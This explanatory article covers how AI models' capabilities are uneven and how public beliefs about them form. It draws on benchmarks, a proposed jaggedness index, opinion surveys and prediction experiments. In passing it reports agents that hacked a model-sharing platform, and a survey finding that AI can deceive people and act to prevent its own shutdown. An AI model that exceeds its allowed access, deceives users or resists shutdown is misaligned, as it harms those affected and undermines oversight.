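# How the public forms beliefs about uneven AI capabilities

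## What an uneven capability profile is

An AI model's capability profile is its measured performance on each task or skill, rather than one overall score. The profiles of current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are uneven in ways that people find hard to anticipate. A model can do work that only a few specialists could do, yet get wrong something that most adults get right. Users try only a small fraction of what a model can do and have to guess at the rest, so their perceived profile of the model, meaning what they believe it can and can't do, may differ greatly from what tests show.

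The strongest public models of late 2026 can do advanced work in mathematics and physics. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing, and in 30 hours it formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

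AI models do less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance jobs. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, it has 240 jobs from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, 3D modelling and audio production. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In July 2026 the best model, Fable 5, produced acceptable work on 16.1% of the jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out this index as one where Fable 5.2, a later model, made a large gain.

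These jobs are hard for people too, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Their length doesn't seem to explain the failures, though, because tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in programming but not reliably so on this index. AI also fails at some tasks that take people a few seconds. In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a set of 180 analogue clock faces. Five people read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of eleven models read 13.3%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the best model a year later at 66.7%, which still leaves one clock in three wrong. Google DeepMind evidently thinks the basics need more testing. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) covered the company's new test in late November. The exam checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions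 are repeated or slightly varied.

### Profiles, benchmarks and jaggedness

Researchers build capability profiles from benchmarks, which are collections of test items that together measure one ability. Averaging the benchmarks gives a convenient ranking but discards most of what a user would want to know. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down one such average, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall score would get the weaker model for that work.

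A profile is also only as reliable as the benchmarks behind it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, gives several reasons to distrust them. GPT-4, a 2023 model, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the older problems had been in the data. A single accuracy score can also hide unevenness within one skill. Researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and the added remark is that five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such versions. Those models are now out of date, but the results still show that "grade-school mathematics" is not a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

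Jaggedness is the degree to which a model's strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently from those of people, so uneven scores alone can't establish it without human scores for comparison. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and that 98% in mathematics, but the two percentages can't be compared directly because one test may be harder than the other. The clock result is odd because people score 89.1%.

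### Where the idea comes from

The observation that machine capabilities are uneven is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that look basic. Reasoning that people find hard needed relatively little computation, while perception needed a lot. This became known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) connects it to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

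Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the word "jagged" in 2023, when they ran an experiment with consultants and described a "jagged frontier" between the tasks AI could do and those it couldn't. The frontier did not match people's sense of which tasks were difficult. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves with his phrase "jagged intelligence". Clock reading still fits Moravec's division between reasoning and perception quite well, but the kiwi problem involves no perception, so a present-day account of jaggedness needs more causes than his.

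### Why profiles are uneven

Training data explains a good part of this unevenness. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with a model small enough to inspect. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides the tiles into order. Bhatia had an ordinary algorithm solve a million random boards, wrote out each solution as a string of symbols, and trained a small GPT (the design behind ChatGPT) only to continue these strings. On 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact moves 2,996 times and solved two of the other four by a different route. Memorization can't account for this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

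Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also lost on a board that was already in order, where the right answer was to do nothing. Its output showed no sign of uncertainty, since it gave its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This is because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is 20 moves or fewer from the solution, so a million training boards would contain, on average, less than one. People learn the puzzle by starting with easy boards, which the model had effectively never seen. This toy model was trained on a single kind of string, while the training text for Claude or GPT-6 Astra covers most of what people write about, but the same mechanism plausibly applies to them. Performance depends on how many relevant examples the data contains,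 and things people find too obvious to write down may well be scarce in it.

A second cause is the further training that developers give a model once it has learned to predict text. Part of this training uses the preferences of human workers who compare answers, and part uses rewards that a program can check. In the automatic version, the model attempts a problem many times, the program tests the results, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This works very well for mathematics and code, but no program can reliably judge qualities such as whether a website is dull. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that such training makes models more jagged, because it improves them at specific tasks, but they leave that for others to measure.

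User reports roughly fit the idea. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something fun. The model read Auden's published scholarship and used it to annotate the poems, and Mollick checked and found no major errors. But Mollick called the first version "accurate and joyless", the next was a children's game with bells to ring, and the model flagged neither problem. Mollick is unsure how much the instructions were to blame.

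Mowshowitz prefers Anthropic's everyday model, Opus 5.5, for editing and notes that it still beats Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge assesses the finished work. But the pattern is not consistent, because Fable 5.2's gain stands out most on the Remote Labor Index, which human reviewers also judge.

Some weaknesses come from the form in which text reaches the model. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These numbers do not directly encode a word's spelling, so the model must have learned it elsewhere in its training. This explains the widely shared failures at counting letters, which look absurd to people who can see the letters.

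Other failures come from missing information and have little to do with ability. When Illingworth was looking for something to offer paying subscribers, Claude proposed a Discord server, an always-open chat channel, and called it low maintenance. Illingworth estimated that such a channel needs hundreds of people posting, probably thousands, plus the host's regular presence. Claude didn't know how many hours Illingworth could spare, which a human colleague would probably have known, and it didn't ask.

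A model's score also depends on its tools and budget. When Fable 5 scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, a second AI agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per job, while the other models had $50. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, credits the checking loop with turning the extra money into better work. The same model would presumably have done worse in a plainer setup, so someone who opens it in a chat window may be using something considerably weaker.

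### Putting a number on it

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure jaggedness. The first step is to choose which tasks to test, and every option has drawbacks. Cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning fit under ten to twenty headings, but users can't easily tell from them whether a model can do a particular job. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but there are too many to handle easily (one European classification has about 14,000). Policymakers might prefer the tasks people actually give to AI, but these change with the economy.

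Each task then needs a human baseline. Take the model's score x, subtract the average human score μ, and divide by σ, the standard deviation, which expresses how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the human average. Morris and colleagues clip the z-scores at a limit, for instance 3 and −3, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

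J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A J of 0 means that the model is better than people by the same amount on everything, or worse by the same amount, so even a very weak model can have a J of 0.

The paper illustrates the method with two Google models, both since superseded, on only two tasks. One is AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares.

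| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score (people: mean 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning score (people: mean 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8%) | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would have placed in roughly the top 3% of the mathematicians and the bottom 16% of the puzzle solvers. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, which are 1.99 and −1.02 here, so J is 1.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor improved at both tasks but far more at the puzzles, which reduced J to 0.91.

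The two z-scores compare the model with different groups of people, because the mathematics baseline comes from expert competitors and the puzzle baseline does not. Against ordinary adults, the mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, and J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 2.0. Test ceilings also affect J. A model with full marks on both tests, 15 out of 15 and 100%, would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and therefore a J of 0.47, even though it showed no weakness on either test. Clipping z-scores at 3 also gives a model that solves open research problems the same score as a person in roughly the top 0.1%. For the strongest models of late 2026, this understates the strengths that get them into the news.

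People are uneven too. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above average in mathematics and half a standard deviation below average at visual puzzles would have a J of 1.00, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Morris and colleagues therefore compare models with whole populations, and count a model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from the typical human one. An uneven person's abilities are still fairly easy to judge because, as Mitchell writes in The Yale Review, one skill in a person often predicts similar skills. That inference is much less safe with a model.

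Morris and colleagues would also like developers to measure the profile that users perceive and compare it with the benchmarked one. If the two differ, users may be prompting badly or the interface may be hindering them. The users may also be right, and the benchmark may not resemble anything they do.

### Whether it will last

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to persist, but they allow that it could be limited to this stage of development and that a sufficiently advanced system would teach itself whatever it lacked.

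Individual weaknesses don't last. The score on clock faces rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later. In between, Stanford's annual AI Index reported 50.1%. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) presented that figure as proof that the jagged frontier persists, but it was out of date within months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% the following July. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI now reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series.

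The peaks have risen as well, so profiles aren't necessarily levelling out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued that models generalise far worse than people and that the problem is fundamental, which would make jaggedness hard to train away. So far, weak spots seem to move rather than vanish, so a user who judges a model by its predecessor's mistakes from a year ago is probably wrong about its current weaknesses.

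Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He finds that its gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. They are also harder to catch than a misread clock. In the Auden course, the model wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them, which only a reader who knows Auden would spot.

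## What different people see of the same model

Two people can try the same model, judge every answer fairly and still form opposite opinions of it, because they have seen different answers. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of one type of task, A, and on 40% of another type, B. Ana's work is mostly A, with eight A tasks and two B tasks in every ten. Ben has the reverse mix. On average they see these success rates:

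Ana: (0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 84%

Ben: (0.2 × 95%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 51%

Ana would probably recommend the model to a colleague, and Ben would say that it fails half the time. Both are describing their own work accurately, but neither 84% nor 51% is the model's success rate on either type of task. Ana has also learned very little about B, because with two tries there is a 36% chance that both fail and a 16% chance that both succeed.

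This example holds everything fixed except the mix of tasks. In practice, Ana and Ben might not even be using the same model.

### Which model gives the answer

In 2023, Mollick would ask audiences whether they had tried the free version of ChatGPT, and almost everyone raised a hand. When he asked about GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, almost no one did. He suspected that most people were indifferent to AI, while a minority were excited about it, because OpenAI had chosen to give away the "bad" AI (quoted in Willison, 2023).

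The gap remains, though the model names have changed since then. The Learning Agency's *The Gap Between AI's Advanced Capabilities And Everyday Use* (2026), an essay for educators, points out that stronger models such as Opus and Sol may handle technical tasks better than Sonnet or Terra, and that the most widely used systems are often not the strongest. Even people willing to pay can't always use the stronger models. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, notes that OpenAI first offered Sol only to selected partners. Anthropic's Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June under US export controls, and only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos, the company's stronger model.

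People's impressions also depend on when they last used a model, and even experts' impressions go out of date. 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the views of Karpathy, who cofounded OpenAI, changed. In October 2025 Karpathy dismissed many AI agents (models that carry out long jobs using software tools) as "slop" and thought that good ones might take a decade. On 26 December Karpathy wrote of never having felt so far behind as a programmer, and by March 2026 had more or less stopped writing code by hand. Anyone who adopted Karpathy's October opinion and didn't check again would have had an outdated view by New Year, even though it came from a very good source.

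People often can't tell from a product's name which model they have used. In April 2026, Willison (2026) asked ChatGPT's voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. The reply was April 2024, which suggested a model from the GPT-4o period. A model can be wrong about its own cutoff, but Willison had no doubt that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT. Willison says this is easy to miss because people would expect the AI that talks to be the smartest one.

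Some products also pick a model for each message. ChatGPT began doing this with GPT-5 in August 2025, sending some questions to a quick model and others to a slower one that reasons before it answers. This saves the company money on easy questions, but if a hard one goes to the quick model, the user gets a weaker answer under the same product name and has to guess why. The AI Downside's *‘I Just Feel Ripped Off’* (2026), a collection of complaints from Reddit and Hacker News, includes one from a Gemini user who suspected Google of throttling older models to force upgrades. The complaint isn't evidence that Google did this, but an ordinary user would have trouble finding out.

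### Tools, prompts and luck

A model can also fail because it lacks access to the data it needs. The Learning Agency gives the example of collecting lesson materials from school, library and museum websites. Many of these sites block automated visitors, so the model needs an official connection that lets one program request data from another. A user without that connection may think the model can't do a simple task, while a colleague whose version has it gets the materials and sees no problem.

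The most alarming news about AI comes from models working with little supervision. The Learning Agency contrasts everyday errors with reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents are most likely when a strong model also has a specific goal and broad access to tools. People who ask for one thing at a time and approve each step are unlikely to see that behaviour, whichever model they use.

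People also ask in different ways. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students who were new to Microsoft's Copilot use it inside a web browser. The students looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend visit to a city, thinking aloud as they worked. Nearly all had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some gave as much detail as possible because they expected a detailed answer, while others split the task into short prompts because they thought the model would miss details in a long one. They had learned these strategies mainly by trial and error, and some from friends or social media. None mentioned any guidance from Microsoft.

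When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, the students often blamed their own prompts. This affects the model's perceived profile, because a user who blames the prompt has no reason to think less of the model, while one who blames the model for the same poor answer will lower their opinion of it. The study had 20 participants, most of them young and 17 of them women, so it can't show how common either reaction is.

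More experienced users seem to get better results. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (April 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. According to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), OpenAI says that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes the same broadening across its individual plans, free and paid. Practice may well explain part of this. But people who got poor results early are presumably more likely to have left, so those who remain may also be the ones whose tasks suited the model from the start.

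Finally, people can see different answers from the same model by chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. Many of the students whom Seymour and colleagues interviewed thought that rephrasing a question would change Copilot's answer, but that asking the same question later would not, unless Copilot's sources had changed. People who believe this have little reason to ask twice, and may mistake a chance error for a fixed weakness.

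The toy model illustrates how much luck can matter. Ben expects about five successes in ten tasks. If many people had exactly Ben's mix of tasks, and each attempt were independent of the others, about one in eight of them would see three successes or fewer and about one in six would see seven or more. Although they all have the same model, work and skill, some would cancel their subscriptions and others would recommend the model to friends.

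### Casual users and professionals

In April 2026 Karpathy argued on X that the public's understanding of AI was splitting in two. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂，全世界只有5000人知道它有多恐怖*, a Chinese report with a rather sensational headline, recounts his two reasons. The first is that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let that experience settle their view. The second is that people use AI for different kinds of work. Even with a $200-a-month subscription, the improvements are concentrated in technical fields such as programming, mathematics and research, while search, writing and everyday advice have improved less noticeably.

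Karpathy attributes the concentration of AI progress in technical work partly to training with automatically checked rewards and partly to developers focusing on that work because businesses pay well for it. In his example, which Willison quotes, ChatGPT's free voice mode fumbles "the dumbest questions" in Instagram videos while OpenAI's best paid coding agent spends an hour restructuring an entire code base. Karpathy thinks people who have seen only one of these talk past people who have seen only the other.

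Press accounts have divided the public in similar ways. In April, Axios described three groups of people: power users, who run agents around the clock; doubters, who know AI through glitchy chatbots and viral failures; and resisters, who understand AI and want no part of it. In July, it described a class divide in which AI feels like a revolution to the heaviest users and like "a smarter search bar" to the average person. By then, nearly half of US adults used chatbots, most commonly to look up information.

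The two parts of Karpathy's argument lead to different predictions about what would happen if everybody got the best model. Let A now stand for everyday questions and B for long programming jobs, and suppose an upgrade raises success on A from 95% to 97% and on B from 40% to 80%. Ben's overall rate jumps from 51% to 83%, and Ana's rises from 84% to 94%. A person who has only A tasks would see two fewer failures in a hundred, which hardly anyone would notice. If real upgrades are like this, free users who do no technical work could switch to the paid model and reasonably keep their old opinion. Researchers could test this by giving paid access to a random group of non-technical users and asking their opinion again a month later.

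Tier and recency clearly explain some of the disagreement, including mockery of the voice mode, but they can't explain why experts with the best models also report basic failures. In early 2026, a popular test of AI was to ask whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash close by. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports that Karpathy, an expert who is also skilled at prompting, marvelled that Opus 4.7, then a state-of-the-art model, could rework a code base of a hundred thousand lines "and yet tells me to walk to this car wash".

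In August 2026 The AI Downside quoted other paying users, subscribers to the most expensive Claude and ChatGPT plans, who were getting slow, over-engineered or off-brief work. The site exists to document AI's faults, so its examples show that people on top plans make such complaints, but not how common they are. Mollick's joyless Auden course likewise came from Fable 5.2. The unevenness of the model itself better explains failures like these, and no subscription removes it.

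In October Karpathy added a third reason, the size of the problems people bring. A question that takes one paragraph to answer can't show whether a model can do a month's work. InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) sets out Karpathy's "funnel" of the world's population, which is based on his own rough estimates. About six billion people have hardly used a language model, and one to two billion use free versions now and then. Some 20 million use the best public models professionally for technical work, and perhaps 5,000 have access to the laboratories' strongest internal systems. By then Karpathy had joined Anthropic, which sells such models.

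Usage data broadly support the shape of this funnel. In December 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers, plus 9 million paying business users. The paying share has grown from 6% (7% with business users included) to about 8%.

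Even fewer people use agents. OpenAI said in September that its agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users, as IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly user count. The figure leaves out people who use only a rival's agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and presumably includes many who use agents for office work that Karpathy wouldn't count as technical. Still, it is the same order of magnitude as the estimate of 20 million.

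Most people have no first-hand impression of generative AI. Microsoft estimates, in a figure cited by 凤凰网, that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used it in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates but averaged 16.2% across the global South. The other four-fifths of this age group must get their beliefs about AI mostly from other people and the media.

### What people believe AI can do

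Surveys about AI can measure beliefs about what a model can do or attitudes about whether AI is good for society, and the two are easy to mix up. In July Axios cited a Pew Research finding that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 16% expect it to benefit society over the next 20 years. Those are attitudes, and they don't imply a low opinion of what AI can do. The resisters in Axios' April account may oppose AI because they think it works.

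YouGov asked about capability directly in a poll of 1,110 US adult citizens on 16–20 July 2026, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Respondents compared AI with people on three kinds of question:

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

Americans who use AI a lot were more likely to rate it above people on all three than those who rarely or never use it. This could be because they use stronger models, are better at using AI, or have tasks that suit it. People who already thought well of AI may also have become the heavy users, and one poll can't separate these explanations.

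YouGov also asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. Compared with a toddler, "better" led "worse" by 45 points, so at least a quarter of respondents did not say AI thinks better than a toddler. Some of them may doubt that a machine thinks at all, in which case their answers reflect their views about minds more than about AI's performance.

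Respondents' opinions of the person being compared with AI also affect their answers. About 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden, and partisans on both sides were more willing to rank AI above the other side's politicians. Asking about "people" in general avoids this partisan bias, though one respondent may still picture a neighbour and another a professor.

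In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how they think chatbots work, and Mishra (2026) analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works?* Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. When asked what happens after someone types a question, 45% said the AI looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the answer the pollsters treated as correct, that it guesses which words should come next. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

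Mishra worries that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust those answers too much, since they assume somebody has verified the facts. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure trust in particular answers. The belief also has some basis, because many chatbots now search the web before answering, though the model still writes the reply and can get it wrong. Regular users did no better than the public as a whole, with 27% choosing the next-word answer and 44% the database.

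Surveys differ considerably on whether people know that AI makes things up, and much of the difference comes from their wording. In the Searchlight survey, about half of respondents knew what it means for AI to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed it. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 how much they agreed with a series of statements, most of which avoided the jargon.

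| Question or statement | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what AI "hallucination" means, from a set of options | Mishra | 51% |
| Agrees: I know what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating | Eom and colleagues | 39.7% |
| Agrees: I have seen AI give me a wrong answer that sounded real | Eom and colleagues | 53.3% |
| Agrees: AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | Eom and colleagues | 65.6% |
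| Agrees: even a definitive answer might still be wrong | Eom and colleagues | 74.4% |

About three-quarters of Americans accepted that a confident answer can be wrong, many without knowing the technical word for it. But a statement as mild as "might still be wrong" is easy to agree with, and agreeing with it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Of the same respondents, 48.8% agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, 25.6% that it can distinguish true from false, and 22.3% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. The students tended to blame the prompt, but only 18% of these respondents went as far as believing that a well-written prompt will always get the truth.

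*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, tried to mark people's beliefs about AI right or wrong. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, it asked 2,000 US adults whether AI could already do various things, would be able to within some number of years, or never would. It scored the answers out of 16. Twenty-four percent of respondents got 12 or more right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many recognised that AI could translate correctly and recommend films, and that it could not yet run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

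These scores depend on the pollster's answer key. One item was whether an AI can experience genuine emotions, which is an unsettled philosophical question, and some of the other answers may now be out of date. A yes-or-no key also can't describe a model that succeeds at a task four times out of ten. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for tighter control of AI, and AI's capacity to deceive and resist shutdown is central to its case.

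High and moderate scorers used AI about as much as adults in general, though low scorers were more likely never to have tried it. Together with the Searchlight result, this suggests that once people have tried AI, using it more doesn't teach them much about what it can do or how it works. YouGov found that heavy users think more highly of AI, but that is different from understanding it better.

### Comparing beliefs with performance

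None of these surveys can establish whether the public overrates or underrates AI, because none compared people's predictions of how a particular model would do on particular tasks with the model's actual results. YouGov didn't specify the model, the questions or the people to compare it with. If the test is a general-knowledge quiz, YouGov's 44% looks far too low, because the strongest models of 2026 would almost certainly beat the average person. But a respondent who was thinking of local bus times, or of a free chatbot that had once invented a restaurant, could reasonably have answered "worse". Repeating the poll next year wouldn't settle the question, because both the models and people's opinions will have changed.

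The average of people's estimates can be accurate when every individual estimate is wrong. Suppose a pollster asks Ana and Ben how often their model succeeds. Ana says 84% and Ben says 51%, which averages 67.5%. The model actually succeeds on 95% of A tasks and 40% of B tasks, which also averages 67.5%, so the public appears to judge it accurately. But if Ana expects 84% on everything, she overrates the model on B tasks by 44 points, and if Ben expects 51% on everything, he underrates it on A tasks by the same amount. To detect these errors, the pollster would have to ask about A and B tasks separately, name the model and its tools, and test that model on the same tasks.

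## Judging AI by what is hard for people

Ana and Ben know roughly how well their model does the tasks they give it most often, but they have to guess about the rest. They might naturally treat the model like a person. Someone who can solve an equation can presumably add fractions, and someone who can't add fractions probably can't solve the equation. Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) formalizes this idea mathematically and tests it in three experiments.

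Chatbots may encourage people to judge AI by what is hard for humans. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out that people learn about each other's minds partly by talking, and that they can approach a chatbot the same way. Most users can't inspect how the system works, so they compare it with what they know best, other people.

### One ability for everything

In the model, someone judges an agent, either a person or an AI. The judge assumes that the agent has a single level of ability, θ, in a subject and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The judge also assumes that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of school tests make much the same assumptions when they turn pupils' answers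 into scores.

Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 15% right. After seeing one answer, the teacher updates this belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Strong students miss 2% of easy questions and weak students miss 20%, so if the new student misses an easy question, the chance that the student is strong is 2 / (2 + 20), or about 9%.

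| The teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 38% |
| Failure on an easy question | 9% | 19% |
| Failure on a hard question | 32% | 29% |
| Success on an easy question | 55% | 40% |
| Success on a hard question | 80% | 51% |

This reasoning is sound for students, because they learn mathematics in roughly the same order and the harder parts use the easier ones. An AI, by contrast, might be either strong, with 90% success on every question, or weak, with 60%. One failure then lowers the chance that the AI is strong from 50% to 20%, whether the question was easy or hard for people. A teacher who applied the student figures to this AI would react too strongly to a failure on an easy question.

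Real systems can be odder than this. Someone who first saw Bhatia's puzzle model lose when it was one move from winning would have wrongly expected it to be hopeless at scrambled boards.

Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who project only partly:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for AI)

λ measures how much a person judges AI by what is hard for people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The theory is one proposal for the human generalization function, which describes how seeing an AI's answer to one question changes what people expect of its answer to another.

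Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projecting human difficulty onto AI may be rational. Users rarely know what a model was trained on, but they have some understanding of what people find hard. Judging the AI separately on each type of task would avoid the errors projection causes, but it would take far more evidence. Projection does less harm when human difficulty predicts the AI's results well.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

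For the first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths questions from TIMSS, an international test for school pupils, and gave them to adults online. They defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. In August 2023, they asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, each question once. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and got roughly one question in five wrong at every level of human difficulty.

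Next, 222 people predicted how another participant had done and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Each person answered ten questions and estimated the chance that the other participant or ChatGPT had got each one right. Accurate estimates earned a bonus. To avoid suggesting a comparison between people and AI, the instructions mentioned only the kind of test-taker each group was judging.

| Success rate | People: predicted | People: actual | ChatGPT: predicted | ChatGPT: actual |
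|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 64% | 67% | 80% | 82% |
| Easiest questions | about 85% | about 95% | about 90% | about 80% |
| Hardest questions | about 30% | about 21% | about 65% | about 80% |

Participants' average prediction for ChatGPT was almost exactly right, but their estimates for individual questions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results, compared with 39% of the variation in how well people did. They overestimated ChatGPT on the easy questions and underestimated it on the hard ones.

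Participants' predictions for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply with difficulty as their predictions for people. They may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have treated it as a very good human test-taker. The second reading is plausible because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people produced almost the same slope when predicting people as the others did when predicting ChatGPT, though this comparison relies on only about 22 optimists.

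The experiment then measured how seeing one answer changed people's estimates, with 231 participants judging a person and 809 judging ChatGPT. Participants estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT would get a hard question right, saw a result on a different question that was either very easy or very hard, and estimated again. Dreyfuss and Raux included a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer because some of its mistakes were hard to believe.

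The fitted slopes imply that a success on a typical hard question raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For expectations of people, the corresponding differences were about 16 and 11 points.

Similarity could also explain the result for successes. Participants were predicting performance on a hard question, so they may have given more weight to the hard success because it was a similar case. Similarity can't explain the result for failures, since it would have made the hard failure more damaging than the easy one. The failure result is therefore cleaner evidence of projection, although the effect is smaller.

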